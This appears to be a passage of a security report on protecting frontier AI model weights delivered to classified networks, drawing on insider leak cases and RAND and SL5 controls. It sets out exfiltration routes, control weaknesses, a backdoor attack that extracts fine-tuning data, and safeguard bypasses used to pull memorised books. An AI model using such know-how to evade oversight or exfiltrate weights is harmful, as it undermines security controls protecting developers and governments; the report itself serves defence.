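Edward Snowden worked for Dell as a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) gives the fullest official account of what he did. He began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, at first with two ordinary tools that administrators used to copy large numbers of files over poor connections. He then used his administrator powers to search colleagues' personal network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials to reach files he wasn't allowed to open. The committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents from JWICS and the NSA's internal network.

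Snowden's copying did not trigger the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal storage was unusually full and asked about it, but he gave an explanation that fitted his job. A site that receives frontier models could easily miss unauthorized copying in the same way, since the engineer who installs the models has a good reason to move a terabyte of data.

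In late March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, with access to more documents. His new desk lacked the type of computer he had been using to take files out, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours, though he had no work reason to be there. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on 5 June 2013, the day the first newspaper story appeared and nearly 11 months after the mass downloads began.

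How the files left the building is less certain, because officials redacted that part of the review. US officials said in June 2013 that Snowden had used a thumb drive (Serrano and Memoli, *Snowden smuggled out data on thumb drive, officials say*). Snowden's own account, as summarised in Shortform's *Edward Snowden*, is that he used micro and mini SD cards, the small memory cards used in phones and cameras. Both accounts involve removable flash storage. This fits the committee's view that a set of changes, including disabling removable media where staff didn't need it and requiring two people for transfers, would have greatly reduced or stopped the theft.

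A guard searching people at the door is much less likely to find a memory card the size of a fingernail than a thumb drive, though the difference matters little to someone deciding which ports to disable. It's also unclear whether Snowden had permission to use such devices. The NSA supposedly banned them, but a former official quoted in Missouri State University's *Snowden stole NSA documents on thumb drive* (2013) said some people had "special permission".

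The number of documents is also in dispute. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer than the government claimed, and that investigators had failed to separate the files he copied from those he had only opened. The House Intelligence Committee did not interview Snowden, and it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee’s Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* called the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest". Three months after that criticism, the committee released a redacted version of the full review, announced in *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). The full text cites NSA records for the dates and tools, so these are more reliable than its judgements of Snowden's character. The 1.5 million figure is best treated as an official estimate of how many documents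 he took.

### The NSA tries to count its transfer agents

After the theft, the NSA began 40 security measures under the name Secure the Net. A 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of them and found that the agency had not effectively carried out three, including a plan to reduce the number of data transfer agents.

The NSA had kept its list of agents by hand, and the list became corrupted in the months before the theft came to light, so the agency didn't know how many agents it had. In January 2014 it required all agents to reapply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the old total, so officials counted this as a reduction and declared the work complete. The number of agents rose steadily over the next 12 months.

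This was at the agency with perhaps the strongest reasons to get it right, in the three years after the most famous leak in its history. Without a current list like the one the SIPRNet checklist requires, an investigator can't tell whom to question. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Controls on who may write to a portable drive don't help much if somebody can reach the drives inside the server.

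The NSA's management agreed with the recommendations but described its extensive progress in a short time as "a good news story". The NSA had reported 34 of the 40 measures complete by June 2015, which supports that description, but the auditors found that it had only partly finished some of those 34.

### Twenty years of material at home

The FBI arrested Harold Martin on 27 August 2016, two days before the Inspector General issued that audit. Martin had worked for several contractors, including at the NSA, and held clearances that gave him access to highly classified material. Over about 20 years he had taken home paper and digital files. Prosecutors said agents had seized thousands of pages, along with dozens of computers and storage devices that held, by a conservative estimate, 50 terabytes of information.

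That figure covers everything on the devices. The government never said publicly how much of it was classified or how each item got out. According to press reports, investigators found Martin after the security company Kaspersky passed on odd messages from an online account. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of keeping national defence information and received a nine-year sentence. Prosecutors did not show that he had given anything to anyone.

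The missing control was an effective check on what a trusted person carried out of the building, year after year. No public reform is clearly a response to Martin's case, because its effects are hard to separate from the changes that followed Snowden's. Many of those changes, such as new restrictions on computer ports, couldn't have helped with files that were already in Martin's house.

### A CIA network without effective media controls

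Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that develops hacking tools. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing material about those tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the theft and other crimes.

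The top of that range is almost 190 times the bottom. Investigators couldn't narrow it because the development network lacked user monitoring and thorough records of server activity. Users also shared administrator passwords and could reach old data indefinitely, and the task force found "no effective removable media controls". Yet the network met every CIA requirement of the time, and officials had certified and accredited it.

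The CIA had protected its main office network much better than the "mission systems" that individual units ran outside the control of the central IT staff. The units often had good reasons for running their own systems, such as speed. A new AI cluster could be similarly exposed if a project team runs it separately and nobody extends the usual monitoring to it. A certificate alone would not show that the cluster was being monitored.

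Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* reports that the government presented evidence at Schulte's trial that he had put outside CDs and thumb drives into a CIA workstation and copied a months-old backup file. It also reports that he tried to make sure 1 terabyte of data transferred properly. The account dates this to May 2017, but the correct year is almost certainly 2016, because WikiLeaks had started publishing in March 2017. This evidence does not identify the device used to carry the tools out of the building.

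The Washington Times (2020) reported that Senator Ron Wyden asked for the task force's findings after prosecutors mentioned them in the case. The public version is heavily redacted. It recommends stricter handling of hacking tools, including separating the tools and the people who work on them, but gives little basis for judging how much the CIA has done since.

### Williams and the contractor's isolated network

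The closest parallel to a theft of weights is the case of Peter Williams, who stole software from his employer's isolated network and sold it. Williams was a senior employee of Trenchant, a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024 and pleaded guilty a year later. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he misused his access to the company's secure network from about 2022 to 2025 to steal at least eight components of hacking tools.

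According to a court document described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams admitted using a portable hard drive to download code from the company's network in Washington and Sydney, then moving it to a personal computer and sending it to a Russian broker. The department's announcement did not mention the drive. Trenchant kept this code on an air-gapped network, but neither account describes the network as classified, so the government's rules on removable media may not have covered it.

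Trenchant learned in October 2024, two and a half years after the thefts began, that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. Williams oversaw the company's internal investigation, which found no compromise of the secure network apart from a former employee who had used an air-gapped device to reach the internet. That finding may have been correct about outside hackers, but an insider can copy files to a drive without breaking into the network.

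In July 2025 Williams told the FBI that the most likely way to take the code was for somebody with access to download it and carry it out on a device such as a phone or an external drive. When agents confronted him with their evidence in August, he confessed to taking the code this way. He had made another sale in June, while the FBI was already investigating.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the thefts cost the company $35 million, and the US government took action against a Russian broker on the day of the sentencing. The public does not know what Trenchant has changed on its own network.

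Williams received about $1.3 million for software worth many times more to his employer. A frontier model would probably interest more buyers than a hacking tool, which can stop working once someone fixes the flaw it exploits. The case also shows that an employee's seniority can't replace a technical control, because Williams stole the software while he was general manager.

### Outsiders usually raised the alarm

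| Person | Time from first known theft to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Manning | About 5 months | Lamo reported her |
| Snowden | Nearly 11 months | He failed to return from leave, and newspapers published |
| Martin | About 20 years | A tip from a security company, according to press reports |
| Schulte | About a year | WikiLeaks published |
| Williams | 2.5 years to find the leak, and about 10 months more to identify him | A foreign broker was selling the code |

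No control on removable media alerted the organisation to the theft in any of these cases. This is partly because attempts that are stopped early are less likely to become public. But the cases show that a large theft can go unnoticed for a long time, even at organisations that specialise in handling secrets.

Most of these thefts came to light because somebody used what the thief had taken. A thief who kept weights for private use would not expose the theft in this way. The CIA task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the agency's data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". A developer might recognise its model if the thief sold access to it, much as Trenchant's code turned up with a broker, but it would have nothing to recognise if a foreign intelligence agency ran the model on its own isolated network.

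### Leaks that needed no drive

Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit and had authorised access to top secret networks. In 2022 he began typing out classified information and posting it to a chat group on Discord, an online messaging service. Later he took printed documents home, photographed them and posted the pictures. He leaked hundreds of documents this way. The leak took more than a year to become widely known, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023, a week after the press reported it.

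Teixeira's supervisors had already caught him taking notes on classified material and looking at intelligence he didn't need. An Air Force inquiry found that some supervisors had failed to report these incidents properly, and that nobody monitored printing effectively. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The Pentagon told its offices to plan for equipment that detects phones and other personal devices in rooms used for top secret work. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

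In May 2025, the Justice Department described an even simpler method when it charged Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. Prosecutors alleged that he copied classified information by hand into a notepad at work, carried the pages out over several days, and used a thumb drive only afterwards, outside the building.

Blocking every port on every computer would not have stopped either man. This is a serious gap for an agency protecting documents, because a single handwritten page can reveal a spy's identity.

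The gap hardly matters for model weights. A closely printed page holds about 5,000 characters, and computer data is usually written in hexadecimal, which uses two characters per byte. A 1-terabyte model would therefore fill 400 million pages. Someone could still write down or photograph smaller secrets that would help a thief, such as a password or a description of the model's design.

### How the volumes compare with a model

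The table compares each theft with an illustrative 1-terabyte model. The figure for Snowden is a very rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be several times larger or smaller. An official told the House committee that the documents, if printed, would make a pile more than three miles high. At a tenth of a millimetre per sheet, that is about 48 million pages. The CIA also expressed its own loss in pages, which equates to about 15.5 kilobytes a page. At that rate, the Snowden documents would total roughly 750 gigabytes.

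| Person | Volume taken | Compared with a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Manning | About 4.5 gigabytes of text (estimate) | 0.45 per cent |
| Snowden | About 750 gigabytes (very rough estimate) | 75 per cent |
| Martin | 50 terabytes on seized devices, not all of it classified | Up to 50 times as large |
| Schulte | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | 18 per cent to 34 times as large |
| Williams | At least eight software components, size not public | Unknown |
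| Teixeira | Hundreds of documents, probably under 1 gigabyte | Under 0.1 per cent |

Insiders have probably taken amounts of data comparable in size to a frontier model before, although the two largest figures are upper limits. Modern drives make this easier. Even the amount in the CIA's highest estimate would fit on five 8-terabyte portable drives.

The comparison is less useful for judging harm, because a thief can use one document without the rest. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the documents that Snowden took, according to the House Intelligence Committee, and the consequences were already enormous. The same share of a 1-terabyte model is less than a gigabyte of weights, which can't produce an answer on their own because the model needs weights from every layer.

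A thief would need most of a model's file, but perhaps not all of it, to get something of value. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers from some openly available models and, after a little retraining, saw only small losses on question-answering tests. Those tests may miss much of what makes a frontier model valuable, and the researchers, unlike a thief with a partial copy, started with the complete models.

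Slow theft also works better for documents than for model weights. Martin could add to his collection for two decades, and an old document may stay sensitive all that time. At Snowden's estimated pace, a thief would need about 14 months to remove a terabyte. By then the site might have replaced the model and deleted the old version, so the thief could not finish the copy. This protection disappears if the site keeps old versions on a backup, like the one Schulte copied.

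One piece of evidence suggests that size can protect data. The Gold folder on the CIA's development network held the finished versions of all its tools and took up several terabytes. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because its size "made it harder to export". But the folder was also better protected than the rest of the network, so size may not have been the main reason. The thief could also take smaller collections instead, whereas someone who wants a frontier model has to take most of a very large file.

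## Where could an insider exploit the delivery path, and what stops them?

An insider who wants to steal a frontier model needs a route that can carry roughly a terabyte, and an isolated network has few of these. The delivery path is the most obvious one because the developer and the site built it to move whole models. It has suitable drives, working ports and people whose job is to handle them.

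### Why the approved path is the likeliest way out

An insider could try to avoid the path by making a computer inside the network send out a covert signal. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their models, RAND (2024) lists experiments in which researchers sent data out of isolated computers by ultrasound or stray radio waves. Such signals are slow. As a stand-in for their speed, take 100 bits a second, which is roughly the limit that RAND suggests for a connection too slow to be much use for stealing a model. A 1-terabyte model would then need

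8 trillion bits ÷ 100 bits a second = 80 billion seconds, or about 2,500 years.

RAND also gives this limit as 400 kilobytes an hour, which is closer to 900 bits a second. At that rate, stealing the model would still take about 285 years, while copying it to a portable drive takes about half an hour.

According to RAND, data usually leaves air-gapped networks on USB drives. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of governments. Most of the insiders behind the largest known leaks also used removable media.

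Research on stealing weights over a network doesn't cover insiders on the delivery path. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who "is not a physical insider" and so can't copy the weights to a USB drive. That assumption is reasonable for a study of network theft, but the paper's estimates of how long a theft would take don't apply to someone who handles the drives.

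Air gaps sometimes fail by accident, which is the best argument against the approved path being an insider's most likely route. Many secret and top secret networks run automatic tests to see whether anything inside can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year. An accidental connection at 1 gigabit a second could carry a terabyte in a little over two hours, so sites should keep running these tests. But an insider can't know when such a connection will appear or how long it will last, whereas deliveries are scheduled.

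Much of the delivery path lies outside the classified network. Someone who copies the weights at the developer's office, or from a drive in transit, does not have to get them past the network's guards.

### The path stage by stage

| Stage | Who has access | Main concern | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's export | Staff who can read the stored weights; administrators of the export computer | Theft, and tampering before the developer signs the files | Two people for every full copy, and a record of each copy |
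| Transport | Couriers, escorts and anyone who stores the drives on the way | Theft | Encrypted drives, with the key held by someone else |
| Import station | Data transfer officers; the station's administrators | Theft if the station decrypts the weights, and malware | A station that can't write outward |
| Installation | The developer's engineers; server administrators | Theft, and tampering after the last check | Two people present, and a signature check just before loading |
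| Backups | Backup and storage administrators | Theft of a forgotten copy, or restoring an altered one | No weights in ordinary backups, or separately encrypted ones |
| Leftover drives | Staff who store, move or dispose of media | Theft | Serial numbers and witnessed destruction |

Export is probably the stage most vulnerable to theft. The weights may be unencrypted at that point, the building is usually not a classified facility, and the staff may have passed only a commercial background check. *AI Security Priorities* points out that such checks typically cover criminal records and past jobs and can't reveal contacts with foreign intelligence or money troubles that leave someone open to blackmail. It also notes that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs under stolen identities.

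Developers can do better than this without government clearances, though perhaps not well enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed. It sorts a developer's staff into five tiers by access. People in the top tier, who have custody of weights, would face interviews, close monitoring and a new check every 13 months. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against a hostile state, or whether governments will have to help.

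An insider can hide tampering most easily during export, before the developer signs the weights, and during installation, after the site's last signature check. The signature should expose any change made between those two points, so swapping a drive in transit is more likely to delay a delivery than to corrupt a model.

Installation is also when engineers most want exceptions, because a new model may fail to start and the quickest fix may be to connect a laptop or try new code. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed software on machines with direct access to the weights, and would ban interactive coding on them. RAND's highest security level similarly forbids connecting an outside device to an isolated network to diagnose a fault, even if an important service is down. A classified site would therefore need to rehearse the installation on an identical machine elsewhere,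 so that engineers find most faults before the real delivery.

### The two-person rule and collusion

The two-person rule requires two authorised people for an action, so neither can do it alone. Thiergart and colleagues would apply it to operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. At least one of the two would have to come from the top tier of vetted staff. They would also require two authorised people in any room that houses the protected network.

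A two-person rule that exists only on paper is easy to defeat, since a busy colleague may sign the form afterwards or lend a password, as some of Snowden's colleagues did. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want equipment to enforce the rule. A computer can refuse to copy a file until two people have approved the request from separate accounts with separate security keys. The second person should also have specific details to check, such as the hash of the developer's signed list and the serial number of the drive. Watching a colleague's screen during the transfer is a poor safeguard, because one copy of a file looks much like another.

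The rule doesn't stop two people who agree to steal together. A team of *n* authorised people contains

possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

so a team of six has 15 pairs and a team of 20 has 190. The draft standard repeats advice from NIST to rotate the duty among staff. If somebody outside a team of six draws each pair at random, two conspirators have a 1-in-15 chance of working together on any given delivery. With monthly deliveries, they would wait more than a year on average. Random pairing is cheap, but it works only if staff can't easily swap shifts.

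A site can also require a third person. At RAND's fourth security level, one or two people cannot physically reach the machines that store the weights without further approval.

### Keys that travel apart from the drives

Sending the key separately from the encrypted drives protects against insiders only if different people handle the two. The developer can strengthen this protection by holding back the key until the site confirms that the drives arrived with their seals intact, so that any drives that go missing on the way stay unreadable.

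Two people can also share control of one key. The developer generates a random number as long as the key and gives it to the first person, then combines that number with the key, bit by bit, and gives the result to the second. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key, but a computer can recover the key from both. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this kind of split knowledge as one way to enforce the two-person rule.

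Separate custody protects the weights only until somebody decrypts them. The later that happens, the fewer people can get at a usable copy. Ideally, the weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the AI chip, so that even the server's administrators never had a readable file. The draft standard calls for chips that can do this, but commercial chips fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. For now, a site has to assume that some of its administrators could obtain the decrypted weights.

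Keys also need protection from covert signals that are too slow to carry weights. A strong key is only 256 bits long, so at 100 bits a second it would leak in under three seconds. RAND says side channels (unintended emissions such as a machine's radio noise or changes in its power use) are probably useless for carrying a whole model but can expose the key that unlocks it. Staff should keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, and the developer should use a new key for every delivery so that a stolen key opens only one set of drives.

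RAND's highest security level bars any way of recovering a lost key. This rule suits a delivery well because the developer can send another set of drives if the site loses the key, but it would be risky for a company's only copy of a model.

### Import stations that can't write outward

An import station doesn't need to write to portable drives or send anything back to the developer, so the site can remove both abilities. The best way is in hardware, with read-only connections for incoming drives, a one-way link into the classified network and no other usable ports. Hardware is better because an administrator can reverse a software setting in seconds, while changing the hardware takes tools and may leave traces.

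Thiergart and colleagues ask for something similar at AI companies. All outside data would wait in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems until it passed screening, and people would review what the automatic screening flagged. They worry mainly about data that a model will read or learn from, such as poisoned training documents. For a delivery of weights, the separation is more useful than the screening, because no scanner can reveal much about what a model will do.

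A station that can't write outward may still keep a copy of everything it has read. Somebody could remove its internal disk, or an administrator could find last month's model in a temporary folder. The site should either keep the weights encrypted while they pass through, or clear the station after each delivery and track its disk as carefully as a portable drive.

### Leftover drives and backups

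A single delivery can leave seven copies of the weights, though the site needs only one to run the model. There may be copies on the export computer, the main drive, a spare drive, the import station, the server that received the files inside the network, the machine that runs the model, and that machine's backups.

RAND treats extra copies as a distinct way of stealing weights, because the security team may guard the main copy well and not know the others exist. Its examples come from other fields. Hackers reached user data at Uber through backups in a less protected system. A laptop stolen from the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records on 17.5 million people. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street; it held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. None of these cases involved model weights, but a drive holding weights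 is just as easy to forget or lose.

For drives, the remedy is bookkeeping. Every drive gets a serial number before anyone writes to it, and at any time

drives issued = drives destroyed + drives in storage + drives in transit.

If a site has issued 96 drives in a year and can account for only 95, it has to find the missing one. When a drive is due for destruction, two people, one of them from outside the transfer team, should check its serial number against the register and watch until the machine has shredded it. Otherwise the transfer team could report a drive as destroyed and keep it.

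This bookkeeping covers only drives in the register. If an insider brings in their own drive and copies the weights to it, the count doesn't change, so a site also needs to control its ports. But tracking serial numbers does address a common weakness, which is that drives get left in drawers because nobody is sure whether they still matter. If staff also destroy the key once the model is running, a drive that was never shredded is still unreadable.

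Backups are harder to count because software makes them automatically, often in several places. If a site leaves the weights out of its backups but can't wait for a new delivery after a failure, it could keep one encrypted spare copy and give the key to someone who doesn't run the backup system. Staff should check the signature and version number again whenever they restore a model. Otherwise, an altered or outdated copy could enter service during a routine repair.

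### Caps and alarms on outbound volume

A cap on outgoing data limits a theft even if nobody notices it. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap around a weight enclave, their name for the isolated group of machines that hold the most sensitive weights. They describe the cap as the last limit on a theft when other controls fail. It works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

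RAND suggests capping network transfers at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years. But RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file or less, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful. The cap would then give two years of protection at most, though the site may well have replaced the model by then.

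RAND's highest level adds another limit of 50 gigabytes a month across every route, including drives and paper. For any model smaller than 12 terabytes, the resulting 600 gigabytes a year is looser than a limit of 5 per cent a year. A thief who used the whole allowance could take a tenth of a 1-terabyte model in two months. Sites with smaller models should set both limits as a share of the model's size.

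The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. How useful or harmful a cap is depends a lot on where it is placed. Suppose 10,000 people on a classified network each receive ten pages of text a day from a model, at 3 kilobytes a page. The machines running the model would send out about 110 gigabytes a year, more than twice what a 5 per cent cap allows for a 1-terabyte model. But that text stays on the classified network, so a cap at the network's outer boundary wouldn't affect it.

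If a cap only blocks traffic, the insider can try again, so the site should also set an alarm that triggers well below the cap. At its fourth security level, RAND wants staff to be able to match every communication from the protected machines to one of a small set of known uses, and to investigate anything else. This is probably realistic for a server that does nothing except run one model.

### Logs that the transfer team doesn't control

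Logs help only if the people whose actions they record can't edit them or be the ones to interpret them. RAND recommends logs that staff can add to but not alter and, at its fourth security level, a one-way hardware link that copies them to a separate network. An administrator of the model's servers then can't remove entries from the copy.

The reviewers should work outside the transfer team and report to someone who doesn't manage it. At Trenchant, the thief oversaw the company's internal investigation. Reviewers also need records from different sources, because agreement between the records would prove very little if the transfer team supplied them all. They can compare the developer's list of copies, the site's order and the log from the import station. If the developer made three copies and the site received two, somebody has to explain the third.

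Log review usually comes after the theft, so it mainly helps by deterring insiders and catching those who steal slowly or more than once. Colleagues may notice trouble earlier. RAND cites a Pentagon report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reviewers should therefore receive reports of such behaviour as well as the logs.

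### What the security levels ask for

RAND defined its five levels in 2024 by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop insiders and criminal groups, and level 5 should stop the most important operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the controls of those below it. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and offered them as a rough guide rather than a certifiable standard.

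| RAND level | Copies of the weights | Media, isolation and outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only on servers, encrypted; the company prevents or searches for stray copies | Guarded data centres |
| 3 | A few central locations; at most 20 people can make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | Most users reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
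| 4 | Storage physically separate from other systems | Hardware cap on output; USB ports removed or blocked; no phones, laptops or drives nearby |
| 5 | A completely isolated network or a sealed hardware module; nobody works alone | Several people approve anything that leaves; each outgoing device holds at most a hundredth of the weights |

For a 1-terabyte model, the last rule limits an outgoing device to 10 gigabytes, which allows a DVD but rules out almost any modern flash drive. Incoming weights need a drive large enough for the whole model, so a site that follows RAND's advice should keep separate media for each direction.

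The levels don't fit a government deployment neatly because RAND wrote them for AI companies protecting their own premises. Level 4 bars third parties from ever accessing the weights, but a government that runs a model on its own servers is a third party. RAND considered models that run on a customer's premises, and at level 5 it expected them to sit inside sealed modules, which nobody had yet built. The levels also cover only theft, not tampering.

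The draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 also covers tampering. It comes from a non-profit task force whose advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. It would put the weights in air-gapped enclaves, each in a single building, with no network link between them. Transfers too large for the cap would have to go on encrypted physical media. Drives would therefore remain the main route for moving a model even under a standard designed to resist the strongest states, so handling them carefully becomes more important as networks get more secure. The passage on these transfers requires only "appropriate physical safeguards". Separate keys, serial numbers and witnessed destruction would be sensible ways to meet that requirement.

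The July 2026 agenda *AI Security Priorities* focuses more on who will pay for this protection and how long it will take. It estimates that companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years. Level 5 would take at least five years and need government help, including air-gapped facilities at secure locations. The task force hopes to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which looks optimistic given that estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against insiders and criminal groups, while others have made no public security commitments.

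The agenda also ranks a sealed module for weights eighth among its top ten priorities. The module would be a single tamper-resistant device that stores and runs the model, accepting questions and returning answers but with no function for reading out the weights. Delivering a model this way would leave no decrypted file at the import station and no leftover drive with a copy on it. A thief would have to take the device itself, and somebody would soon notice it was gone. Firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away. Until then, deliveries depend on people handling drives properly.

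### Do more approvals create more insiders?

Every control that needs another person adds someone who could be the insider. A site that adds approvers, witnesses, key holders and log reviewers may go from five trusted people to 20. RAND's experts disagreed about a similar problem, how many people at a company should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

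Whether the extra people help depends on how well they check each other. As a rough guide,

risk of theft ≈ number of people × chance that each is a thief × chance that the second person fails to stop them

Suppose that one person in a thousand would steal the model if they could. If five people can each act alone, a thief needs no one's approval, and the risk of theft is about 0.5 per cent. With 20 people under the two-person rule, the chance that the group includes a thief rises to about 2 per cent, but the thief now needs a colleague's approval. If the colleague approves the request a quarter of the time, the risk is again 0.5 per cent. If the colleague approves it one time in 20, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent. These figures are only illustrative and ignore collusion and repeated attempts, but they show that the objection holds only when colleagues approve requests carelessly.

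An approver doesn't need access to the weights. Someone can approve a request after seeing the order, the hash and the drive's serial number, without an account on the server, a key or permission to enter the room. Someone witnessing a drive's destruction needs to see the drive but not read it. RAND likewise suggests that limiting what people can do with the weights eases the dispute over how many people should have access. Approvers and witnesses still learn when and where drives will move, which would be valuable to an outside thief, so a site should tell each of them only about the deliveries they have to approve or witness.

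## Can weights or other model files leave a classified network?

Data leaves classified networks every day after review. A model's original weights rarely need to leave, because the developer has its own copy. Weights that the government has trained on classified data are much harder to release, because nobody can show what they contain. Developers also want reports of faults and misuse, and the drives eventually wear out and must be disposed of.

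### The original weights

Copying an unclassified model to a secret network doesn't make the model secret. Using it doesn't change it either. The Claude models on the Pentagon's systems are static, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from Pentagon work. But the copy is on a computer that also holds secrets, and somebody could have added classified text to the file. Security staff therefore protect the copy at the network's classification level until an authorised person has established that it can leave.

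That is different from a formal downgrade, which Executive Order 13526 (2009) defines as a decision that classified information needs a lower level of protection. The decision belongs to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority to declassify. Nobody classified a commercial model's weights, so there is no classification decision to revise.

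Moving the weights to a lower network requires an approved transfer. Under the NSA's policy, the requester gets written authorisation from a supervisor and a security officer, and the data goes onto brand-new media. The requester should consult a classification adviser but remains responsible for getting the level right.

No one can responsibly vouch for most files they can't read. Original weights are an exception because a reviewer can check them against the developer's signed list of hashes, as the site did when they arrived.

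Releasing model weights from a classified network is rarely useful, since the developer can make another copy at its own office. The developer would want the site's copy only if the hashes didn't match and somebody might have tampered with the model, but in that case the reviewer can no longer vouch for the files. The site could instead send out a one-page list of the parts that had changed and let the developer's cleared staff examine the weights on site.

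### Training on secrets

In 2026 the Pentagon began planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the training would use a copy of the model in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with a clearance. Officials planned to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

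No public guidance appears to address how to classify the resulting weights or whether the company could ever take them off the network. The 2009 order covers anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it "in new form". It is unclear whether weights count as a new form of the documents they were trained on. A cautious official would assume they do and give the weights the highest classification of any document used in training.

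Reversing that decision would be difficult because a large training set might include reports from the CIA, the NSA and several military commands, and each agency decides when to downgrade its own information. A refusal by any one of them would keep the weights where they are. The same problem arises inside the government, because moving a tuned model from a top secret network to SIPRNet also transfers it to a lower classification level.

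### How much a model memorises

A language model mostly learns general patterns, but it also memorises some of its training text and can repeat it word for word. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated the limit by training small models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same figure held for a model with one trillion parameters, then

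capacity = 1 trillion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 450 gigabytes

or about 150 million pages of text. A real model needs much of this capacity for general knowledge, so it would memorise far less, but there would still be plenty of room for secrets.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel and measured how much of it came back nearly word for word:

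| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 per cent |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 per cent |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking is less useful than the finding that a large model can hold almost a whole book.

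A famous novel is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet and models memorise repeated text much more readily. An intelligence report might appear in the training data only once, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that each appeared in only one training document.

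Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the Pentagon's plan in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They planted a backdoor in openly available models, then fine-tuned the models on new data, as an unsuspecting customer would. Under practical conditions, they recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 training questions exactly by querying the tuned models. The attack requires a dishonest supplier, or an insider who tampers with the weights before the customer's training, so it doesn't show how much an honest developer's model would leak. But it gives the government another reason to check where a model came from before training it on secrets.

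### Why nobody can certify the trained weights

Unlike an outside researcher, a government reviewer has the training documents, and can give the model the start of each passage to see whether it supplies the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of test and found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

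Suppose that the government trains a model on a million secret documents, that the model memorises passages from 1 per cent of them, and that the test catches 99 per cent of those. Then

documents missed = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100

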